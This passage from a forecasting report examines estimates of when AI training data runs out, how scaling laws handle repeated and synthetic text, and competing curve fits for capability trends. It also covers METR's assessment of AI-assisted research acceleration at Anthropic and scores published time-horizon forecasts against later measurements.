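But developers preferred higher-quality text, such as books, scientific papers, code and selected web pages. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that digitised books contained 0.6–1.8 trillion words, papers 0.6–1 trillion and public code 0.3–4.2 trillion. Because these three sources made up roughly 30–50% of existing high-quality training sets, the researchers scaled the sum up to 9 trillion words to cover all high-quality text. They expected this stock to grow by only 4–5% a year.

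The table shows when training sets would reach the size of each stock. It includes the revised forecast from 2024, which is in tokens of about 0.8 English words each.

| Forecast | Stock | Central year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, high-quality text | 9 trillion words | 2024 | 2023–2025 |
| 2022, all text, from past growth | 740 trillion words | 2032 | 2028–2039 |
| 2022, all text, from compute | 740 trillion words | 2040 | 2034–2048 |
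| 2024, usable public text | 300 trillion tokens | 2028 | 2026–2032 |

Villalobos and colleagues inferred from the 2022 dates that AI progress might slow, though they listed several reasons why it might not. Those reasons got less attention than the dates. Palazzolo wrote in *Are We Running Out of Training Data?* that language models might soon hit a "quality wall".

### What moved the date

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho et al., 2024) attributes the four-year change to two findings. Carefully filtered web pages turned out to be as good for training models as books and papers, which made the stock of high-quality text about five times as large. Developers could also train on the same text several times, which increased the effective stock by another factor of two to five.

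The estimated stock of text rose about 30-fold, from 10 trillion tokens to 300 trillion, but the projected exhaustion date moved by only four years because the use of text grows exponentially. Use has to grow 2.3-fold a year to go from 10 trillion tokens in 2024 to 300 trillion in 2028, and at that rate each doubling of the stock delays exhaustion by about ten months. Even adding all private messages and closed social media would delay it by only a year and a half.

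The date also depends on how developers use their compute. Many train a smaller model on more text than would give the best performance for their training compute, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. If developers used five times the best-performing ratio of text to model size, they would reach the limit by 2027, and at 100 times, by 2025.

The revised forecast is more optimistic about capability. Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to invest heavily in substitutes for human text as it became scarce, and to succeed. The news coverage left out some of that optimism. Fortune (2024) reported a warning from Tamay Besiroglu, one of the researchers, that the field might struggle to keep up its pace once it had used up the available text.

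### What a shortage does to a scaling law

A scaling law predicts a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts unseen text, from the model's size and the amount of training text. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, give this version for one collection of web pages:

loss = 1.87 + 521 ÷ *N*^0.353 + 1,488 ÷ *D*^0.353

*N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable values in the model, and *D* is the number of training tokens. The first term is a floor, because nobody can predict language perfectly. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the amount of training text grows.

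If text runs out, the third term stops shrinking, but developers can still make the model larger. At the best split of compute between model size and text, a little more compute lowers the loss by the same amount whether it goes to size or text. The shortage therefore makes almost no difference to the loss at first, but the difference grows as the model gets larger and the amount of text stays fixed. The next table applies the formula to a developer who had the best split when the text ran out.

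| Growth in compute after the text runs out | Growth with unlimited text that would lower the loss equally |
|---|---|
| 10-fold | 6-fold |
| 100-fold | 18-fold |
| 1,000-fold | 32-fold |
| Unlimited | 51-fold |

Villalobos and colleagues use a different version of the law and put the limit at about 100-fold. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it takes almost three years to grow 100-fold. According to the table, developers would still get 63% of the usual gain from compute over that period, measured on a logarithmic scale. The trend line would bend gradually, so a forecaster would struggle to distinguish the first year of the shortage from noise.

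### The value of repeated text

The table assumes that developers use each text once. To find out what further passes are worth, Muennighoff and colleagues trained about 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters. They fitted this formula to 182 of the runs:

effective text = *U* + *U* × *R** × (1 − e^(−*R* ÷ *R**))

*U* is the number of different tokens, *R* is the number of passes after the first, and *R** is a constant that they estimated at 15.39. Each pass is then worth about 6% less than the one before. For one unit of text, 4 passes and 40 passes give

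1 + 15.39 × (1 − e^(−3 ÷ 15.39)) = 3.73

1 + 15.39 × (1 − e^(−39 ÷ 15.39)) = 15.17

| Passes | Equivalent passes over fresh text | Value of the last pass |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 | 97% |
| 4 | 3.73 | 85% |
| 16 | 10.6 | 39% |
| 40 | 15.2 | 8% |
| Unlimited | 16.4 | 0% |

Training on a text for four passes is almost as good as training once on four times as much text. In one test, a model that made four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that made a single pass over 178 billion. Forty passes use ten times as much compute as four passes but are worth only about four times as much.

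The constant *R** is less certain than a figure given to one decimal place implies. The formula also discounts parameters beyond the number that suits the amount of text. When Muennighoff and colleagues left out that discount, *R** fell from 15.4 to 2.9, but the share of variation that the formula explained fell only from 78% to 74%. With the lower constant, 40 passes over the same text are worth 3.9 passes over fresh text instead of 15.2.

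They also removed runs in which extra passes made the model worse, because the formula can't represent that outcome. Later experiments suggest that this outcome is common. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) found that a second pass is worth 87–102% as much as fresh text, but that heavy repetition can leave a model worse than a single pass would. On average, repeated text was worth half as much as fresh text after four or five passes at ordinary ratios of text to model size, and after about ten at very high ratios. The 2023 formula puts that point at about 25 passes.

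*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) replaced the discount with a penalty that grows with the number of repeats and with the model's size relative to the amount of training text. For 500 million tokens and a fixed compute budget, the new formula gave an optimum of 2.2 billion parameters and three passes over the data. The 2023 formula gave 950 million parameters and seven passes, and the resulting model predicted text less well.

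These corrections matter for anyone planning 40 passes over the data, but they hardly change the exhaustion forecast. If each repeat is worth half a fresh pass, five passes are worth 3 fresh ones and ten are worth 5.5, close to the factor of two to five that Villalobos and colleagues used. But the newer experiments used models of at most about 2 billion parameters, so nobody has shown publicly that the same numbers hold for frontier models.

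### What developers did instead

Researchers responded in several ways besides repeating text, including by changing how they trained models. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how to train with plentiful compute and scarce text, reasoning that web text grows by 3% a year while pre-training compute grows fourfold. With standard methods and only 200 million tokens, a 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than a 600-million-parameter model.

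The larger model did better once they greatly strengthened weight decay, which keeps parameters small to discourage memorisation. They then averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimate that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to reach the same loss as the combined method. That reduction would postpone exhaustion by about two years if text use grew 2.3-fold a year. They expect it to persist with more text, but the estimate is for training on 200 million tokens, less than a millionth of the estimated stock.

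Developers also used models to write training text. For Trinity Large, a model from the American company Arcee, the data company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). About 6.5 trillion came from rewriting good web pages in other forms, such as questions and answers. Arcee drew its 17 trillion training tokens from a 20-trillion-token mixture, so synthetic text may have made up as much as 40% of the total.

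Rewriting can also make poor text useful for training. In *From Data to Device* (2026), a small model rewrote German web pages of low educational quality as textbooks or blogs. Models trained only on the rewritten pages did about as well as models trained on pages that were better to begin with. But the rewriting model has to be good enough. In experiments in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), a model with 1 billion parameters produced no useful rewrites. Rewritten text also depends on what the original pages and the rewriting model already contain, so it is a weaker substitute for text about new subjects.

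Reinforcement learning needs even less human text when a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming. Developers can then use compute to generate training material, as long as they have enough such tasks. DeepSeek trained its V4 models on more than 32 trillion tokens, then used reinforcement learning to develop specialist models for separate fields and merged them into one model.

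Where neither method works, developers can pay people to produce data. 姚 (2026) reports in *大模型竞争进入下半场* that revenue at Snorkel AI, which sells training data designed with experts, grew 18-fold in a year.

### Training sets and the remaining stock

Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024. DeepSeek used 33 trillion for V4 Pro in 2026, according to The Decoder, after filtering out automatically generated web pages. Other recent models were trained on fewer tokens. *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion and the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) reports 8.2 trillion, both including synthetic text. The leading American laboratories don't publish their figures.

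The 2024 estimate of the stock is still in use, and 姚 cited its range of 2026 to 2032 in October 2026. DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens are about a ninth of the estimated 300 trillion. From Llama 3 to V4 Pro, training sets grew about 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, they would reach 300 trillion tokens in late 2031, or in late 2028 if growth returned to 2.3-fold a year. The 1.5-fold rate is weak evidence of a trend because it comes from only two models, and the stock could be anywhere from 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens.

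Slower growth in training sets could mean that good text is already getting scarce or that developers prefer to use compute for reinforcement learning. The published totals are consistent with both explanations.

### Judging the forecast

The 2022 forecast combined three claims, which were not equally accurate. It correctly predicted that training sets would pass 9 trillion words in 2024. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 12 trillion words.

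The estimate of high-quality text, with an interval of 4.6 to 17 trillion words, was too low. Filtered web pages alone raised it to about 40 trillion. The interval allowed for uncertainty about how many books and papers exist, but not for the chance that developers would change their standards for good text. Developers had chosen to make books, papers and code 30–50% of their training sets, and the forecast treated that choice as a limit.

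Whether a text shortage would slow capability gains is harder to judge, because developers never ran out of usable text. Models improved faster after the predicted date, largely thanks to reasoning models, but gains from reinforcement learning could have hidden a slowdown in what models learn from text.

### Whether substitution could have been estimated

Villalobos and colleagues had already named most of the substitutes in 2022, including synthetic data, better use of existing data, and better ways of finding good text in poor sources. But they left all of these out of the calculation, so their intervals apply only if developers do nothing about the shortage.

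They could have put rough numbers on some of them. If substitutes make a stock *k* times as large, then

delay in years = log *k* ÷ (log yearly growth of use − log yearly growth of stock)

With use growing 1.69-fold a year and the stock 1.045-fold, each doubling of the stock delays exhaustion by 1.4 years. If a forecaster in 2022 had thought that filtering might make between 1% and 20% of the 740 trillion words usable, their estimate of the high-quality stock would have been 1.8 to 17 times as large, and their exhaustion date one to six years later. That wide range would have included the later revision.

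Forecasters could also have measured the effect of repeating training data. Muennighoff and colleagues published their results about six months after the forecast, and many of their test models were small and took little compute to train. Galactica, a 2022 model, had already improved steadily over four passes through its data.

Synthetic text and reinforcement learning were much harder to quantify. Villalobos and colleagues wrote that synthetic data could make the stock of training data practically infinite, but they didn't know how useful or expensive it would be. A forecaster could have treated that possibility as a separate branch of the forecast and given it a probability, but couldn't have reliably estimated the size of its effect.

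Forecasts based on an input limit tend to overstate the break because researchers can measure the limit with today's methods, while many of the substitutes don't exist yet. The bias should be largest when developers see the shortage coming years ahead and have money to spend on avoiding it. In 2024 the leading laboratories spent far more on compute than on data, so they could afford to spend much more on data. One forecast isn't enough to estimate how often substitution works, though. Chinese developers, for example, have only partly replaced the chips they lost to export controls.

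### The case that the limit is only postponed

A commenter in *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* thinks a shortage of text will probably cause some trouble at 2026 levels of compute and much more at the levels expected for 2028 to 2030. On this view, models trained with 2024 levels of compute still had enough text, so their success is no evidence about later ones. The commenter holds the view tentatively, because most public research on training methods assumed unlimited text, and a few years of deliberate searching may find a way around the shortage.

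The arithmetic supports part of this view. The stock of human text grows by only a few percent a year, so any fixed saving in data delays exhaustion only once. Repeating text eventually stops helping, filtering can't recover more good text than exists, and reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer. 姚 also warns that synthetic text is filling the web, and that repeatedly training on it can make models less accurate.

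Some developers may already be short of data. Stan (2026), in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, reports that Chinese accounts for only 1.3% of web content and that Beijing plans to build national AI datasets by 2028. In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues made a similar point about most languages. A model can apply much of what it learns from English to other languages, but English text teaches it less about local law or culture.

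A compute slowdown would delay the limit further. The optimal amount of training text grows with the square root of compute, so it grows 2.2-fold a year when compute grows fivefold, but only 1.3-fold when compute grows 1.7-fold. A forecaster who expects both a compute slowdown and a text shortage shouldn't add their separate effects, because the slowdown makes the shortage milder and later.

A forecast to 2028 needs little or no adjustment for limits on text, given the estimates of the text stock and the gradual decline in returns. A forecast to the early 2030s needs a scenario in which models gain less and less from additional training on text. The size of that slowdown should depend on how well synthetic text and reinforcement learning work outside mathematics and programming, which will matter more by then than the exact number of words on the web.

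## Fitted curves: reasoning models and AI-assisted research

AI capabilities grew faster after 2024, the year developers had been expected to run short of good training text. Forecasters disagree about how long the faster growth will last, partly because they fit different curves to it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that reasoning models follow a steeper straight line. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted S-curves to overlapping data and concluded that growth could soon level off. A second change may have begun since then, as AI systems do more of the work of developing their successors.

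### Eight curves and four measures

In its study, published in April 2026, Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each of four measures of progress. The first two are the ECI and the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. The third combines several mathematics tests on one scale, using the same kind of S-shaped formula as the ECI. The fourth is a similar index for WeirdML, a benchmark on which models write machine-learning code.

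| Curve | What it assumes about progress |
|---|---|
| Single line | Constant speed |
| Separate lines for reasoning models and others | A jump, a new slope or both when reasoning models appear |
| Line with at most one bend | One change of speed, at whatever date fits best |
| Line with a logarithmic term | Slight, gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | Speed rises by the same amount every year |
| Power law | Speed rises as a power of time |
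| Exponential | Speed rises by the same percentage every year |
| Hyperbola | Speed rises without limit as a certain date approaches |

A flexible curve can fit old data closely and still forecast badly, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their errors on later models. For the ECI, it first fitted the curves to models released up to June 2024 and measured their errors over the next six months. It then repeated the test through the rest of the series, adding one model at a time to the fitting data. It also prepared the data in four ways, and the main conclusions held each time. One of the four fills in the days between record-setting releases so that a busier release schedule doesn't look like faster progress.

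On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, progress had clearly sped up, and fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best forecasts overall. Reasoning models showed both a level shift and a slope change, starting from a higher level and then improving two to three times as fast as the others.

Several of the accelerating curves did almost as well, so Epoch AI doesn't give a precise growth rate. The choice of curve matters for a long forecast. A straight line rising 14 ECI points a year gains 28 points in two years. An exponential that starts at the same rate and doubles it over those two years gains about 40, a level the straight line would take almost 11 more months to reach.

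The study's evidence on the cause of the break is weaker. Within a few months, developers began using more compute for each answer, relied more on reinforcement learning and had models write out their reasoning. The label "reasoning model" covers all three changes. The date of the break is also uncertain. Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Epoch AI has placed the start of the faster ECI trend in early 2024, months before the first reasoning model came out. If that is right, something else caused part of the acceleration.

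The result also doesn't mean that forecasters could have predicted the break, because the slope of the line for reasoning models can't be estimated until several such models have scores. Hardly any of the eight curves can represent a slowdown among reasoning models, since most assume constant or rising speed. The study is good evidence that progress sped up, but it didn't test whether progress was about to level off.

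### Why WeirdML showed no acceleration

On WeirdML, a single straight line gave the best forecasts. Epoch AI offers two explanations. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers haven't focused their reinforcement learning on working under such limits. The index also has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so a moderate change in slope might not show up.

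If the first explanation is right, the break is confined to the skills that developers train for. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. METR's November tests also fit this explanation, because judgment lagged in them. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A forecaster who extends a trend in legal advice or research planning therefore has little reason to make it two or three times steeper.

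### Multiplying two S-curves

Ge and colleagues used METR's time horizons for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They began with a single S-curve:

horizon = *c* × σ(*a* × date + *b*)

Here *c* is the ceiling and σ is the S-shaped function from the ECI formula. The curve's inflection point is the date on which the horizon gains the most minutes per day. The curve is then at half its ceiling, and its percentage growth rate has fallen to half of what it was at the start. The fitted curve put this point at 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper came out, whereas METR had argued that any such point lay far in the future.

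Their second model treats reasoning as a separate technology:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The base term stands for everything that improves a model apart from reasoning, such as its size and its training text. The base and reasoning terms both follow S-curves over time, and the reasoning term is zero for models that don't reason. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each term contributes. On the METR data, the base curve inflects in November 2024 and the reasoning curve on 6 June 2026. The combined forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens.

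Because the two terms multiply, rapid gains in one can make up for slowing gains in the other. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves grows exponentially at first, grows more slowly as each technology matures, and levels off after the last one. If this account is right, the exponential trend came from scaling up models until about 2023 and has come from reasoning since.

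The forecast therefore depends on whether another technology as important as reasoning is coming. Ge and colleagues leave that question to others. They point out that extending METR's line means predicting further breakthroughs, which is reasonable if breakthroughs keep arriving as often as before. Under the double-counting rule, an unadjusted baseline also assumes that they will.

### The weakness of the fit

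The paper compares the curves by their average squared error on the same models used to fit them.

| Curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| One S-curve | 27 |
| Two S-curves, multiplied | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Two flexible curves (splines), multiplied | 512 |
| Two exponentials, multiplied | 2,875 |

These errors are weak evidence of which curve will forecast best. The single S-curve was bound to do well, because Ge and colleagues chose its parameters to minimise exactly this error. METR's exponential was fitted to minimise errors in the logarithm of the horizon instead, and the multiplied curves were fitted to the models' success on individual tasks. The two multiplied exponentials in the last row could have matched the METR curve's error of 340, because they become a single exponential like METR's if γ₂ is almost zero. Their error is eight times as large because they were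 fitted to task success instead.

Measuring squared errors in the horizon itself also gives almost no weight to early models. GPT-2's horizon was a few seconds, so a curve can miss it by a factor of ten with almost no effect on the fit, while a 10% miss on GPT-5 has a large effect. A handful of models from 2025 therefore largely determine when the single curve bends. METR's objection to S-curves, that small differences in early data can produce very different ceilings, applies here too. Ge and colleagues acknowledge the problems with testing curves on the data used to fit them and present their model as a plausible alternative rather than a forecast to rely on.

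### Later time-horizon measurements

Later measurements soon conflicted with the single S-curve. If it passes close to GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, two months after the inflection, its ceiling must be below about 4.6 hours. Cotra gives Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, a horizon of about 12 hours. Even the bottom of its 95% interval, 5.3 hours, is above that ceiling. METR's switch to a larger set of tasks in January 2026 could explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it.

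The top of the interval is 66 hours, so the measurement provides much less information about how fast the trend had become. METR has few very long tasks, and for many of them it relies on guesses of how long a person would take. Understanding AI concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact. Todd found that Opus 4.6 was on or slightly below the existing trend at 80% reliability.

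The model with two S-curves is harder to rule out. At its June 2026 inflection, the reasoning term is at half its maximum, so further gains in reasoning can at most double the horizon. The base term is already past half its maximum, so it can add less than another doubling. Under this model, the horizon can therefore grow less than fourfold after 6 June 2026. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, fourfold growth would take until late February 2027, and the horizon would have grown only 2.4-fold by METR's update of 20 November.

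In that update, five months after the predicted inflection, Kinniment and colleagues still found rapid improvement, which counts against a plateau but doesn't exclude one. METR had to estimate how long people would take on the longest of the added tasks, so errors in those estimates could make the trend appear to speed up or slow down.

### Reinforcement learning as a temporary boost

The prediction that growth in the time horizon would slow in 2026 or 2027 depends on an argument about compute budgets. Developers can increase a small part of their training compute much faster than the total, but only until that part becomes a large share of the total.

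Suppose reinforcement learning starts at 1% of training compute, total training compute grows fivefold a year, and developers increase reinforcement learning compute 35-fold a year. After two years, reinforcement learning uses about half of the total. If its share then stays the same, its compute grows only fivefold a year, which is 55% slower on a logarithmic scale. If ability rises with the logarithm of reinforcement learning compute, the gains from this source also slow by 55%.

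The trend would then return to its old slope at a higher level. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months instead of every seven would leave the horizon 11 times as long as it would otherwise have been, a lasting level shift equal to two years of ordinary progress. A forecaster who mistook this shift for a permanent change in slope and extended the steep line for two more years would predict a horizon 11 times too long.

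The slowdown hadn't arrived by late 2026. METR still saw rapid improvement in November, and in its assessment of Anthropic, described below, it found faster progress than in 2025. The best sign of a slowdown was Opus 4.6's ordinary result at 80% reliability, but that was a single model measured in February. The original prediction also allowed for a slowdown in 2027, so it could still prove correct.

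A single large increase in model size could also have kept the overall trend steep for a while, even if reinforcement learning was already contributing less. Todd notes that Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times as large. To separate the effect of model size from that of reinforcement learning, a forecaster would need each laboratory's spending on each kind of training. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw such figures at Anthropic, but the company treats them as highly sensitive.

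### METR's estimate for Anthropic

In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) presented evidence that AI-assisted research had sped up progress at the company. METR drew on eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work. METR's team, equivalent to two and a half full-time staff, interviewed about 15 employees and examined the company's benchmark results, training compute, staff numbers and use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

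The estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before applies to well-specified tasks. The comparison period, March 2024 to October 2025, includes the first year of reasoning models, so the estimate describes an acceleration beyond the one those models brought.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, called the AECI.

| Analysis of the AECI | Speed since October 2025, relative to before |
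|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 |
| 95% interval | 1.5–2.8 |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1–2.9 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |

Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called this judgment substantially uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, but thought that factors other than AI had probably mattered more in late 2025. From these figures, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) infers that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. A rough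 check agrees, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, and adding that to 1 gives about 1.7.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid revealing information that could help other developers. METR could report its main conclusions and say when they depended on redacted material. But it wrote that much of that material had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled whether the conclusions were right. The 1.9 deserves more weight than the 80%, because METR could publish an interval for the 1.9 but little of its reasoning for the 80%.

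### What a doubling requires of researchers

Doubling the speed of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out roughly how much. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) As in Whitfill and colleagues' model, training compute and better methods both contribute to capability, so if compute growth stays the same, methods have to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. If methods supply a fraction *s* of progress, then

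required speed-up in methods = 1 + 1 ÷ *s*

Methods have to improve three times as fast if *s* is one half, and 2.5 times as fast if *s* is two thirds.

Finding better methods also takes both labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so the gain in labour has to be the square of the gain in methods. To allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and its causes, Cotra uses a two- to threefold gain in methods, which means researchers have to work four to nine times as fast. Working faster also uses up ideas sooner and makes new ones harder to find, which raises the figure to perhaps tenfold after several months. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12-fold.

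What matters most for a forecast is whether AI's help to researchers keeps growing. If AI made researchers ten times as productive but its help then stopped growing, progress would speed up at first and then slow as good ideas became scarcer. The trend would return to its old slope at a higher level. For the slope to stay twice as steep, AI's help has to keep growing. If it grows faster still, because better models are better at research, the trend curves upward. Cotra's simplest extrapolation of that case reaches superintelligence within a year.

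According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that at 80% reliability, the horizons forecasters derive from ECI scores are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than an extension of METR's trend implies. If research consists mostly of such messy work, doubling the speed of progress on well-specified tasks may speed up research less than the simple extrapolation assumes.

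### Google DeepMind's different answer

A month before METR's assessment, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. AI was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved.

Partial automation doesn't have to make the trend steeper. It may only keep progress at its old speed as the work gets harder, and the parts that people still do can delay the rest.

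Anthropic and Google DeepMind may have been at different stages. A forecaster projecting the trend of the best model from any company should give more weight to the leading company, because it sets the new records. For the industry's average progress, METR's 1.4 for all developers is a better starting point than its 1.9, and it is consistent with some companies having little or no acceleration.

### How soon forecasters could detect each change

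A jump is easier to detect than a new slope. If individual models scatter around the ECI trend by about 2 points, one model that lands 6 points above it is a strong sign that something has changed. But a forecaster needs several more models to tell whether the slope has changed too.

A rough formula for the waiting time comes from the standard error of a fitted slope. Suppose developers release *m* informative models a year, the scatter around the trend is σ, and the slope changes by Δ a year. The change reaches twice its standard error after *T* years, where

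*T*³ = 48σ² ÷ (*m*Δ²)

The table assumes eight models a year. It uses a scatter of 2 points for the ECI and a measurement error of about 0.9 doublings for the time horizon, as implied by Opus 4.6's interval.

| Change | Time to detect |
|---|---|
| ECI growth rises from 6 to 14 points a year | 9 months |
| ECI growth doubles from 14 to 28 points a year | 6 months |
| ECI growth rises 1.4-fold, from 14 to 20 points a year | 11 months |
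| Time-horizon growth halves from its current rate | 17 months |

These times are optimistic, because the formula assumes the forecaster knows the old slope and the date of the break exactly. Time horizons have been a poor test of the temporary-boost argument because their errors are so large. With the errors in the last row, a return to half the current growth rate at the start of 2026 would not be detectable until the middle of 2027.

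The first reasoning model came out in September 2024, so by this formula the steeper ECI slope should have become visible around June 2025. In March 2025, METR had already suggested, based on only six models, that growth might have sped up in 2024. Epoch AI published its tests on unseen data 19 months after the first reasoning model came out. A forecaster who waited for that study would have used too flat a trend line for most of that time.

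Anthropic's staff could see the company's acceleration before anyone else could. In spring 2026, the company fitted lines with a bend to its index. Growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.9-fold, with the bend at Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. It rose from 15.7 to 67.4, or 4.3-fold, with the bend at Opus 4.6, about ten weeks later. This larger increase was mostly due to Mythos Preview. The 1.9-fold increase matches METR's later estimate, but nobody could have known then which bend was right. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the old trend.

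Todd thought at the time that it was too early to tell. He considered the most likely explanations to be chance, Anthropic catching up with its rivals, or an unusually large training run, and suggested checking whether the next one or two big releases were also above the trend. Forecasters outside the company then had another problem because, as Mowshowitz points out, the public models alone fit a single jump at Mythos followed by progress at the old speed. The steeper slope appears only with the unreleased models, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

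In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated from that version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

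Finding out whether AI caused a speed-up takes longer still. After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview to human research. Surveys of how much AI helps staff are quick but unreliable. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

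Experiments have become harder to run as well. In early 2025, METR found that software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. By early 2026, METR (2026) thought AI was probably speeding developers up more than before, but its follow-up experiment provided only very weak evidence of how much. METR had cut developers' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part, and it couldn't reliably measure how much time developers spent on tasks when they ran several AI agents at once.

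## Published AI forecasts compared with outcomes

In early 2026, some forecasters published numerical forecasts even though it was unclear whether the time horizon was growing faster than before. On 14 January, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra predicted the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours.

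### Cotra's forecast for the time horizon

Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest reported horizon in January, at about five hours. Cotra knew of two candidate slopes and later added a third. Cotra also noticed later that counting from January omitted the month since Opus 4.5's release on 24 November 2025. The last column corrects for this.

| Doubling time | Period it comes from | End of 2026, counting from January | End of 2026, counting from release |
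|---|---|---|---|
| 212 days | 2019–2025 | 16.4 hours | 19 hours |
| 118 days | 2024–2025 | 43 hours | 53 hours |
| 3.5 months | 2025 only | 54 hours | 68 hours |

Cotra started from a rule of thumb of two doublings a year, which gives 20 hours, then raised the estimate to 24 hours because growth might have sped up. On a logarithmic scale, 24 hours is about 40% of the way from the slow line to the 118-day line. The 43-hour figure, which Cotra hadn't worked out at the time, is above the forecast's 80th percentile, so the forecast implied a less than 20% chance that the horizon would keep growing as fast as it had since 2024.

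Five weeks later, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 14.5 hours, then lowered it to about 12 after correcting a modelling error. Even the 118-day slope would have given only about 8 hours by that model's release. The measurement was rough, since METR had only 19 tasks that take people more than eight hours and had timed people on just five of them. But Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 at least once in six attempts. In March, Cotra concluded that the January forecast was much too conservative and that the trend over the previous year would have been a better guide than the trend over the previous seven. Cotra guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, which is about where it would be if it kept doubling every 3.5 months from 12 hours.

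The latest measurement is from METR's November update. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about 40 hours, or one work week. The horizon has been doubling every 3.6 months. If 40 hours is the final figure, the January forecast was 0.7 doublings too low and the March guess was 1.3 doublings too high. Cotra may therefore have given too much weight to one imprecise measurement when revising the forecast.

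That comparison is provisional because the forecast doesn't resolve until 31 December, and OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since GPT-6 Astra. METR's new tasks also include more open-ended work, while Cotra's 100-hour figure referred to software tasks like the old ones. The result also depends on which models METR has time to test. METR warns that its list is not a complete record of the most capable models, and the list still had no figure for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5 after the 8 May 2026 update.

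Errors in the human completion times also affect the horizons. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%. An error that raises every horizon by the same percentage doesn't change the growth rate, so scoring a forecast of growth is safer than scoring a forecast of hours. Scoring growth doesn't help much when the tasks change, because the error may change with them.

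Cotra forecast the ECI by extending its trend without adjustment. The record in January was 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so Cotra predicted 169. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra now lead the index. The year should therefore end close to the unadjusted trend or above it. Doubling the slope in January would have produced a forecast of 185.

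### A line fitted just before a break

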